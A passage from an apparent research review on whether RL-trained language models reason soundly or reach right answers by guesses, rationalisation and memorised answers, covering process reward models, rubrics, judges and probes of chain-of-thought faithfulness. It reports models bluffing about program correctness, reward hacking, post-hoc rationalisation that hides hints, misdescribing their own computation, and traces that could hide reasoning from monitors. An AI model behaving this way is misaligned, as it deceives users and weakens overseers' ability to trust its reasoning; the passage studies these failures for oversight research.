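They also tested whether improving a model's reasoning steps before RLVR would help. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on full reasoning traces for 43,500 maths problems and another on only the final solutions. The copy trained on traces produced more right answers with justified steps. It then improved on new problems after RLVR, both with eight training problems and with majority votes in place of an answer key. The copy trained on final solutions did not improve or got worse. Training on 52 billion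 tokens of mathematical text beforehand made the benefit of traces much larger. The traces may also have taught the model to write more or to backtrack, so better-justified steps may not fully explain the improvement.

### When guessing pays better than trying

The theorem compares sound attempts with unsound ones, but a model that tries to reason soundly may fail. Suppose a model gets 15% of hard four-option questions right when it tries to derive the answers. Blind guessing gets 25% right, so outcome rewards favour guessing, even if sound derivations nearly always reach the right answer.

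Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a similar choice. A model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns r if a checker confirms the failure. The answer "correct" always earns b, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. On a buggy program, the model can therefore bluff for a certain b or look for a failing input, which earns r with probability p. To a first approximation, training favours the honest attempt when

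p · r / b > 1.

One coding model started with p = 0.735, so the reward for a valid failing input has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff.

The experiments covered programs, logic puzzles and school maths. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in near-total bluffing. Most runs well below 1 did, but some just below it recovered because practice raised p. In all four runs on one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest answers fell substantially at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In control runs, a lottery decided whether an honest answer received r, with the odds fixed at the model's initial chance of receiving it. Every control run at that ratio collapsed into bluffing, because better attempts were no more likely to be rewarded than bad ones.

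Derivation may have the same advantage over blind guessing. Training can raise the success rate of derivations if the model keeps attempting them for long enough, but it can't make blind guesses among four options right more than a quarter of the time. A larger reward for honest attempts helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, both coding models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

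Models could bluff without losing the relevant information. On the simpler logic task, a probe fitted before training could still largely distinguish the two kinds of puzzle from the activations of collapsed models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that, in arithmetic, RLVR changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of reasoning errors.

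### Removing guessable questions

Developers can also lower the guess rate by choosing different questions. Rahman and colleagues kept problems that a model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, which removes those that are too easy or too hard. But a model that guesses blindly on a four-option question will be right about 4 times in 16, so a question it can't solve at all can still pass this filter.

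One remedy is to have the model answer each question several times without writing any steps, then remove the questions it gets right. Eight random guesses would include the right answer to a four-option question 90% of the time, but to an AIME problem less than 1% of the time. The filter would also remove questions that the model can solve without written steps. This may matter little, since Yu and colleagues found that models can learn such tasks just as well by answering directly. The filter would miss shortcuts that need written working, such as the false rule in text C.

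*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) keeps multiple-choice questions but improves the wrong options. A model whose reasoning is flawed may still pick the right option, either at random or because it systematically prefers it. Adding options makes random success less likely, but not by much if the model can easily eliminate them. Suppose the options for the last digit of 7 to the power 2026 are 4, 5, 6 and 9. A model that knows only that a power of 7 can't end in 4, 5 or 6 will always choose 9. With the options 1, 3, 7 and 9, it would have to guess.

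A good wrong option also matches the answer that a particular mistake produces. If the options for 7 to the power 2016 include 9, the rule in text C leads to that wrong answer, which training can then discourage.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Better questions reduce the number of lucky guesses, but a model still earns nothing for admitting it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that under such all-or-nothing scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper used this scoring.

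They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability c can expect to score

c − (1 − c) · t / (1 − t)

by answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that has narrowed the last digit to two equally likely candidates would score 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average by guessing, so it should abstain.

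Kalai and colleagues recommend this scoring for benchmarks, but as a training reward it can make a model decline to answer too often. Bottman and Oblomkov penalised wrong answers while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, of which it initially got 70% right. The ratios they report correspond to penalties of about 3 and 9, or confidence thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. The model kept answering with the smaller penalty, but in both runs with the larger one it ended up answering at most 3% of new problems.

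The larger penalty should have taught the model to answer only when it was at least 90% sure, as it probably was on many of these problems. But at its average success rate, answering earned less reward than abstaining, and the model apparently learned to abstain on nearly everything before it learned to tell easy problems from hard ones. A developer could start with a small penalty and raise it as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov had some success with a similar schedule on the logic puzzles, rewarding honest attempts generously at first and then cutting the reward.

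Even a well-chosen penalty discourages only guesses the model is unsure of. A model that is confident in the rule in text C, or that remembers a leaked answer, will still answer and will get full marks whenever the answer is right.

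## Step-level feedback as a remedy

A grader who reads the steps can mark text C down even though its answer is right. An RLVR run produces far more solutions than people could read, so developers have people mark a limited number, then train a process reward model to score the steps of new ones.

### Building and using a process reward model

The developer splits each solution into steps, usually at line breaks, and asks people to label them. Text C has three steps. A labeller should accept the first, because 7 to the power 6 does end in 9, and reject the second, which claims that exponents ending in 6 all behave like 6. Lightman and colleagues used no labels beyond the first mistake, so the last step of text C would have no label. Uesato and colleagues counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so the last step would also be labelled incorrect, even though it follows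 from the rule in the second.

The reward model is usually a language model that reads the problem and the steps so far. After each step it gives a probability r that the step is correct. If y is 1 for an accepted step and 0 for a rejected one, a common training loss is

loss = −[y · ln r + (1 − y) · ln(1 − r)].

If the reward model gives the false rule a 0.7 probability of being correct, the loss is 1.20. At 0.1 the loss is 0.11, so training pushes the probability down. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes generative reward models, which write a critique of the step before they score it.

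To compare whole solutions, the developer combines the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, so if the steps of text C score 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60, the solution scores 0.06. Other developers take the lowest score (0.10) or the last one (0.60). The last score suits a reward model that scores each step together with everything before it, but if the model scored each step separately, the last score would ignore the low score of text C's second step. Multiplying favours short solutions, since even thirty steps that each score 0.98 give a product of 0.55.

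The simplest use of these scores is to rank solutions. The solver generates many solutions to a problem, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the sample includes both text B and text C, checking the final answer can't distinguish them, but a good process reward model will give text B a higher score.

The scores can also guide a search or serve as rewards. In one of Uesato and colleagues' methods, the solver generates 96 versions of the next step, the reward model selects the best, and the solver continues until it reaches an answer. The developer then fine-tunes the solver on the resulting solutions. Others use the step scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the solver gets feedback even when it rarely reaches a right answer.

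### The two founding comparisons

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision in 2022, using GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right answers with at least one incorrect step. People checked the steps of 200 right answers for each system.

In the table, "answer-trained" solvers started from a few worked examples in the prompt and then trained on their own solutions that reached the right answer, as in STaR. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right. Every system generated 96 solutions per problem and selected one.

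| Solver | How the system selects a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-trained | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer-trained | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
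| Trained with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions, then trained with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions, then trained with a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The solvers in the first two rows have similar final-answer error, but the answer-trained one made reasoning errors almost twice as often. In one problem, it had to work out how many face masks a man uses every 2 days if he uses 6 a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

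Process labels made little difference once the system had an outcome reward model. The reasoning error rates of 4.4% and 3.5% are too close to tell apart, since the second would be 0.5% if both raters had to agree on an error and 6.5% if one were enough. The outcome reward model was trained without step labels, yet its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps is easier than checking the final answer by working it out. This fits the theorem that outcome feedback can contain nearly as much information as step feedback.

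They warn that the result may be specific to problems where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. If the guess rate is high, an outcome reward model is trained on many solutions like text C labelled as successes, so its training does less to teach it what a correct step looks like.

A reward model can also help a system decide when to abstain. When Uesato and colleagues let a system with a process reward model skip the 30% of problems where its selected solution scored lowest, final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

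Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a competition-mathematics benchmark. They fine-tuned both the solver and the reward models from GPT-4. When the process reward model chose among many solutions per problem, the system solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

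On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question to choose from, the process reward model reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. All these figures, including the 78.2%, measure only whether the final answer was right. They show that step labels help to find right answers, but not how many of the chosen solutions were sound.

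The two reward models also trained on different solutions. To save effort, Lightman and colleagues had mostly shown labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite their wrong answers, since these had to contain a mistake the model had missed. They estimate that a label chosen this way is as useful as about 2.6 randomly chosen ones. Labellers would seldom have seen Text C under this policy because its answer is right. They could still have seen its false rule in a solution about 7 to the power 2016, where the rule gives the wrong digit.

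For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions. The large process reward model replaced human labellers, which made it affordable to label the same solutions in different ways. One small model was trained on labels for each step, another on the large model's label for the whole solution, and a third on whether the final answer matched the key. The model trained on step labels did best, and the one trained on final answers did worst.

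This design separates two benefits of step labels. The model trained on whole-solution verdicts beat the one trained on the answer key, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to better labels for false positives, solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. The further gain from step labels comes from knowing where the first mistake is. They consider the whole-solution verdicts the fairer baseline because MATH arguably overstates how much of a problem false positives are for outcome supervision elsewhere. The comparison with the answer key may be more relevant for a developer whose problems have a high guess rate.

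### Labels from sampled continuations

Step labels from people are expensive, so developers looked for ways to produce them automatically. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, describe a method called OmegaPRM that needs only an answer key. It takes the beginning of a solution, has a model finish it k times, and calculates

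c = (number of continuations with the right final answer) / k.

If two out of three continuations are right, c is 0.67. The developer can use c as the label, or label the beginning as correct whenever c is above 0. Earlier methods sampled continuations after every step. OmegaPRM looks for the first mistake by repeatedly halving the solution. It samples continuations from the middle, then searches the second half if any succeed and the first half if none do. With 16 steps and eight continuations per test, this takes about 32 continuations instead of 128.

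Luo and colleagues collected 1.5 million labels without human marking and trained a process reward model on them. With that model, the accuracy of a version of Gemini Pro on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. The system also took a weighted vote among many solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

These labels measure how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from a given point, not whether the steps up to that point are valid. After the false rule in text C, a model will always answer 9, whether it accepts the rule or ignores it and solves the problem properly, so c is 1 and the false rule gets a perfect label. If the exponent is 2016, a model that accepts the rule always gets the wrong digit and c is 0, although the rule is equally false in both solutions.

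A sound step can also get a poor label. If the model that writes the continuations can't divide by 4, it has to guess the remainder when it continues from text B's correct statement that the four digits repeat forever, so c for that statement is about 0.25. On the question about 2026, this method would rate the false rule in text C four times as high as this true statement.

Luo and colleagues treat a beginning as correct if even one continuation reaches the right answer, and their search assumes that false positives and false negatives don't occur. How much this matters depends on the guess rate. If a faulty beginning leaves the model to guess with a 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one of eight continuations is right is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. With a 1% chance, it is 8%. Using more continuations makes c a better estimate of the chance of success, but it also makes a bad step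 more likely to be marked correct because of a lucky guess.

An outcome reward model in Uesato and colleagues' experiments learned to estimate, after each step, the probability that the solution would end in the right answer, because every step was labeled with whether it did. Sampling several continuations from a step estimates the same kind of probability with less noise. A reward model trained on such labels scores individual steps, but the labels are still based on outcomes.

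Some automatic methods do check validity. FOVER, described in Zheng and colleagues' survey, labels steps using formal verification tools, which works only where a program can translate the steps into a formal language. Another method, BiRM, uses a reward model to score the correctness of the steps so far and separately estimate the chance of success. After the second step of text C, an accurate model of this kind would give a low score for correctness and a high one for success.

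### Rubrics against miracle steps

Step labels can also miss faults in the solution as a whole, and some of the shortcuts in Ren and colleagues' audit consist entirely of valid steps. A rubric, or marking scheme for a specific problem, can list what a solution must establish, whatever method it uses. For the last-digit problem, it might require the writer to justify any rule connecting exponents with last digits. Text C would lose marks under this requirement, as would a version of text B that listed four powers of 7 and assumed the pattern continued.

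Mang and colleagues used rubrics mainly to reduce miracle steps, where a muddled solution suddenly reaches the correct expression. In one of their examples, a model has to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tries two pairs that fail, then gives the correct pair without showing where it came from. It checks the equation for n = 1 and presents the pair as the only solution.

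To see whether the model might already have access to such answers, Mang and colleagues had it answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had written a miracle step and 63% for problems where its solution was unsound in another way. This fits the idea that the model has memorized the answer and gives it when its derivation fails. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link is only a correlation, and some of these problems may be easier to guess or approximate.

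Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the reward model's training data by writing a rubric for each problem and using it to score solutions from 0 to 10. The reward model, which has 4 billion parameters, learned to predict those scores from the problem, the rubric and the solution. It was then tested on detecting right answers with unsound reasoning. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flawed solutions a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.69. A similar-sized model that had only a list of common faults scored 0.55, and an existing process reward model with no rubric scored 0.38.

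Mang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice with reinforcement learning, once with rewards for right answers and once with the rubric scores as rewards. The table compares the resulting models. The first two rows give the percentage of AIME 2024 problems solved within 1,024 attempts, and the others give the number of unsound solutions of each kind.

| Measure | Rewarded for right answers | Rewarded by rubric |
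|---|---|---|
| Solved, counting any right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Solved, counting only right answers with sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Skipped conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out 0 | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions having more places for mistakes. Length doesn't seem to have biased the judge toward approval, because longer solutions were slightly less likely to be rated sound.

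Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training data and judged the final solutions, so a kind of mistake that it overlooks could have survived all three stages. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found an F1 of 0.90 and no bias toward the rubric-trained model. But the share of problems solved with sound reasoning is as sensitive to rare mistaken approvals as it was in Wen and colleagues' comparison, though the fall in miracle steps is less sensitive to them.

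Among right answers that the reward model gave the top score of 10, 17.6% had unsound reasoning. The model also stayed fixed during training, so it could undervalue new methods that the solver discovered. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from rubrics and how much from learning to imitate a strong model's scores. Mang and colleagues say that testing this would require Gemini to score solutions without rubrics, which they considered too expensive.

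### Checking the judge's reasons

A judge can also reach a right verdict for bad reasons. This is easy when it only has to choose the better of two responses, because a blind guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares this task with solving MATH-500 problems. Models often chose the right response but gave a flawed critique, while they seldom reached right answers to the MATH problems through invalid reasoning. The paper attributes the difference to the large number of possible answers in mathematics. The low rate on MATH-500 doesn't extend to all mathematics, since the audits of harder competition problems found many more unsound solutions.

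Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained judges on their reasons as well as their verdicts. They started from a dataset in which experts had compared pairs of responses and explained their choices. A language model broke each explanation into separate, specific points. The judge then listed its own reasons, and another model matched them one to one with the experts' points. Rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that the judge's list covers.

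In one example, the task was to write short advertisements, of at most 100 characters, for a game called Tips. Experts preferred the second of two responses because the first left out the game's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, although the second failed to mention playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second, but o3's reasons matched three of the experts' four points and o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini praised the second response's emoji and noted that its heading described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but did not check their length.

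The training reward is

reward = verdict × rationale,

where the verdict is 1 if it matches the experts' choice and 0 otherwise. The rationale score is higher when the judge finds more of the experts' points and puts them near the top of its list. Suppose there are four expert points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. At the first match, all of the reasons so far are matches; at the second, two out of three are. The score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. With the wrong verdict, the reward is 0.

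Wang and colleagues compared this with training on the verdict alone. During training, both judges came to choose the experts' preferred response about equally often, but only one kept giving specific reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
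| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The rise in one-sided praise suggests that the judge often picked a winner first and then praised it. Training on reasons also improved verdicts on new tests. The larger of the two judges improved from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, which tests difficult reasoning, and from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench. A model trained with this judge's feedback did better at creative writing than one trained with the verdict-only judge. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts began to contradict them, so the reward had to cover both reasons and verdicts.

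The method measures agreement with what experts wrote. Their explanations may be incomplete or may be justifications written after the fact, as the studies of human annotators found. A judge could also learn to write similar explanations after choosing a winner in some other way. The gain was much smaller in creative writing, which the training data didn't cover. Still, the judge's verdicts improved on new tests, which suggests that it learned more than a style of explanation.

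Graders of proofs can report faults that aren't there. DeepSeekMath-V2, which trained on graded proofs, used what Wang and colleagues call a "meta-verifier" to penalise these. Without this check, a solver that loses marks for imaginary errors in training may abandon a sound method.

### When process rewards fail

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried many kinds of process reward and found none that helped. They tested three small Qwen models on two tasks. In one, the model reads statements comparing the prices of dishes (for example, two burritos cost 12 dollars less than two crab cakes) and must work out the price of another dish. Half the problems lack a necessary statement, and the right answer to those is "Unknown". The other task asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules.

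Rewarding only right answers failed completely on the price problems, where all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which was right for half the problems. Liu and colleagues found that none of the step rewards they tried gave a useful signal on either task with any of the models, even though step rewards give a model credit for working out some of the prices. They divided the solutions into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit markers. They took rewards from a language-model judge, from a comparison of intermediate values with the correct ones, and from measures of the model's uncertainty. They also tried different ways of combining these with the reward for the answer.

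They report no scores for these attempts, so we can't easily tell whether the rewards were inaccurate or the models wrote too few correct steps to earn any. The comparison with correct values should have been fairly accurate on the price problems, so inaccurate labels probably don't explain all the failures. Even when a reward looked plausible, it suited only one of the two tasks. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of attempts, as though the model had written it, worked better. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then solved 99.3% of the price problems, but the other two solved only 61% and 66%.

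DeepSeek also gave up on process rewards while developing DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to label steps reliably in large numbers. They expected a learned reward model to lead to reward hacking, where the solver learns to score well without doing the task properly.

Later tests support that last concern. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models from two families and concluded that they respond more to fluency than to logic. This weakness matters less when a developer only ranks solutions from a fixed solver, as Lightman and colleagues did. In reinforcement learning, the solver changes in whatever way raises its score, so a weakness that rarely affects ranking can dominate training. Fluent solutions with false steps would then be a more serious problem than text C, whose error is plain to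 anyone who checks it.

### What step labels cannot judge

Even a perfect process reward model would give texts B and D the same score, because neither contains a false step. Step feedback can discourage only rationalisations that reach the answer through a false step, and the fall in miracle steps suggests that it often does.

A solver trained with step feedback could learn to find answers through sound steps, or it could keep finding them as before and get better at writing sound steps to go with them. Either would raise its score and lower the reasoning error that Uesato and colleagues measured. They note that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent its internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations.

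Some developers keep graders from seeing the trace during training because a model rewarded for traces that look good may learn to hide faulty or unwanted reasoning instead of giving it up. That would make the trace less useful to people who monitor the model. Graders can still grade the steps of the final written solution, although what the model learns from that feedback may also affect how it writes its trace.

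## Tests that look past the text: interventions and probes

No reader can tell text B from text D, but if a model wrote the text, researchers can test the model. They can change a line of its trace and rerun the model with no memory of the first attempt, which they couldn't do with a person. They can also record and alter the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token.

### Cutting the trace short and adding errors

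Suppose a model wrote text B, about the last digit of 7 to the power 2026. One test is to cut the trace just before the sentence about the remainder and force an immediate answer. If the model answers 9, it can reach that answer without writing down the division. A second test is to change the remainder from 2 to 3. If the model now answers 3, the third digit in the cycle, its answer depends on the written remainder. If it still answers 9, it either ignored the line or corrected it without saying so.

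Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran both tests on a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged only four sentences. For the first test, they cut each trace after every sentence in turn. For the second, another model wrote a mistaken version of one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the other model changed 24% to 20%, the original model computed 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% wasn't an option, it chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer.

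The last two columns below show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the trace. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
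| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers depended most on its reasoning trace in tasks where it did badly without one. But the LogiQA results show that a trace can influence answers without improving them. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on most tasks, larger models depended less on their traces.

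If the answer stays the same after the trace is cut short, the model can do without the rest of the trace, but it may still use the rest when it is there. In the test with mistakes, the model can correct the mistake as it continues. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by corrupting one step and deleting everything after it.

### Reading the answer before the trace begins

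A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as a model's eventual answer, from the model's activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for five instruction-following models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the activations at the last token before the trace, then subtracted the average for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes". The probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point in the resulting direction.

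Cox and colleagues measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. Most results were above 0.9, but on logic puzzles they ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. They then took 50 correct answers for each model and task and replaced the trace with an ellipsis, or with a wrong trace that implied the opposite answer. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B.

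| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removing the trace | Answers changed by a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logic puzzles | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Plausibility of sports claims | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

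On anachronisms, the answer was available before the trace, and the model hardly needed the trace to give it. But a wrong trace usually changed the model's answer, so the early answer wasn't final.

The sports result shows how much the method of removal matters. The ellipsis changed 52% of correct answers while the prompt's examples still showed full reasoning. When the researchers also removed the reasoning from the examples and asked for a bare answer, the model got 77.8% right. At that accuracy, at most about a quarter of the answers it got right with a trace could have become wrong. Some of the changes in the first test therefore probably came from the mismatch in format.

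A probe may also detect a property of the question rather than a decision. Cox and colleagues think their directions represent general concepts such as "implausible", which determine the answer in context, rather than a thought like "my answer is A".

### Changing the answer by steering

Cox and colleagues tested whether these directions affect the answer by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations at every token after the prompt, a technique called steering. This changed answers more often than equally large additions in random perpendicular directions, most clearly in the two largest models. In one example, a model had correctly judged a claim about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible, but under steering it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the claim. In another, a steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that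 they were.

Cox and colleagues argue that a model has to reason fairly well to invent a suitable false premise, so steering didn't simply break it. Their data partly contradict this. In a random sample of 200 wrong answers under steering, an automatic judge found 47 with false premises that supported the conclusion and 40 with true premises that didn't. Another 108 had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow even from those, which looks more like breakdown. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that steering may also have changed some answers directly, because it acted on the answer tokens too.

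None of these five models had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. GPT-OSS 20B had, but on that model the probes exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than random pushes.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found stronger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call one of the software tools listed in the prompt. Before the first token of the trace, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the trace and were nearly perfect by the end. The early and final predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

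Steering at full strength reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally answered that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it wrote in its reasoning that the user must want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100.

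The probes might have done well partly by detecting whether a listed tool fitted the request. That doesn't explain the steering results, since a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. But steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call on one benchmark changed 62% of decisions when the model wrote a trace and 29% when it didn't. If the decision were final before the trace began, writing a trace shouldn't make it easier to change. The trace may help to form the decision, or it may just give steering more tokens to act on.

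Other probes predict whether a model will rationalise. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. Some models switched to that option and justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes could predict this before the trace began, even when it was hard to detect from the trace.

### Comparing a probe with a reader

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how long a model keeps writing after its answer is predictable. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions, GPQA-Diamond and a corrected version of MMLU. GPQA-Diamond has harder science questions. At points throughout each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, made the model answer immediately, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read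 the text and name the answer the first model had settled on, if any.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and mostly improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as a performativity rate, the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the reader's accuracy curves. As a simplified example, suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 98% over the trace, and the reader's from 30% to 96%. The slopes are 0.18 and 0.66, so the rate is 0.48.

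For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so harder questions didn't remove the difference for that model. These figures are not the share of reasoning that was for show. Nor does a rate of 0 mean that everything was visible in the text, since a probe that stayed 20 points ahead throughout would also give 0. The reader was allowed to give no answer, which discouraged it from solving the questions itself, so its accuracy reflects what was disclosed in the trace and not everything a reader could work out.

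In 215 of 522 MMLU traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. In one of these, on a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. Remarks that signalled backtracking or a sudden realisation were less than half as common per step in these traces as in the rest, which suggests that these remarks often reflect real uncertainty. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when the remarks appeared and when the probe's prediction changed.

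Another question was about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe at first predicted the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in the trace, and both the trace and the probe switched to another option. Anyone who had stopped at the early prediction would have missed the step that determined the answer.

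### Following the computation

A probe can show when an answer becomes predictable, but not how the model computed it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to follow the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, with components called features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features led to each output and checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

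For example, the model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used an intermediate step that it never wrote down, although a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed. A bare answer like text A can come from unwritten steps of this kind.

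Lindsey and colleagues also examined three arithmetic cases where the model wrote similar-looking working. In the first, the model computed the value it wrote down, in the second it made the value up, and in the third it worked backwards from a hint. Barez and colleagues describe the third case, a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model needed the value of a cosine and wrote 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, so its working ended in 4. A reader with a calculator could catch a wrong cosine, but couldn't tell whether the model had made it up or chosen it to fit the hint.

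A model can wrongly describe how it got an answer even when it did compute that answer. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

These cases show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even those explain only a small part of what the model does.

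### Models trained to rationalise

Researchers seldom know for certain how a model reached an answer, so they can't easily check whether a diagnostic test works. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* by training models to reason in known bad ways. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think and three kinds of puzzle, including counting the business days between two dates.

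One copy trained on 5,000 puzzles of each kind with correct traces. Another trained on the same traces, but its prompts also contained the answer. The target texts were therefore identical, as texts B and D are.

Their necessity measure compares the probability p of the model's answer after its trace with the probability q of the same answer when the prompt tells the model not to reason:

necessity = (ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q).

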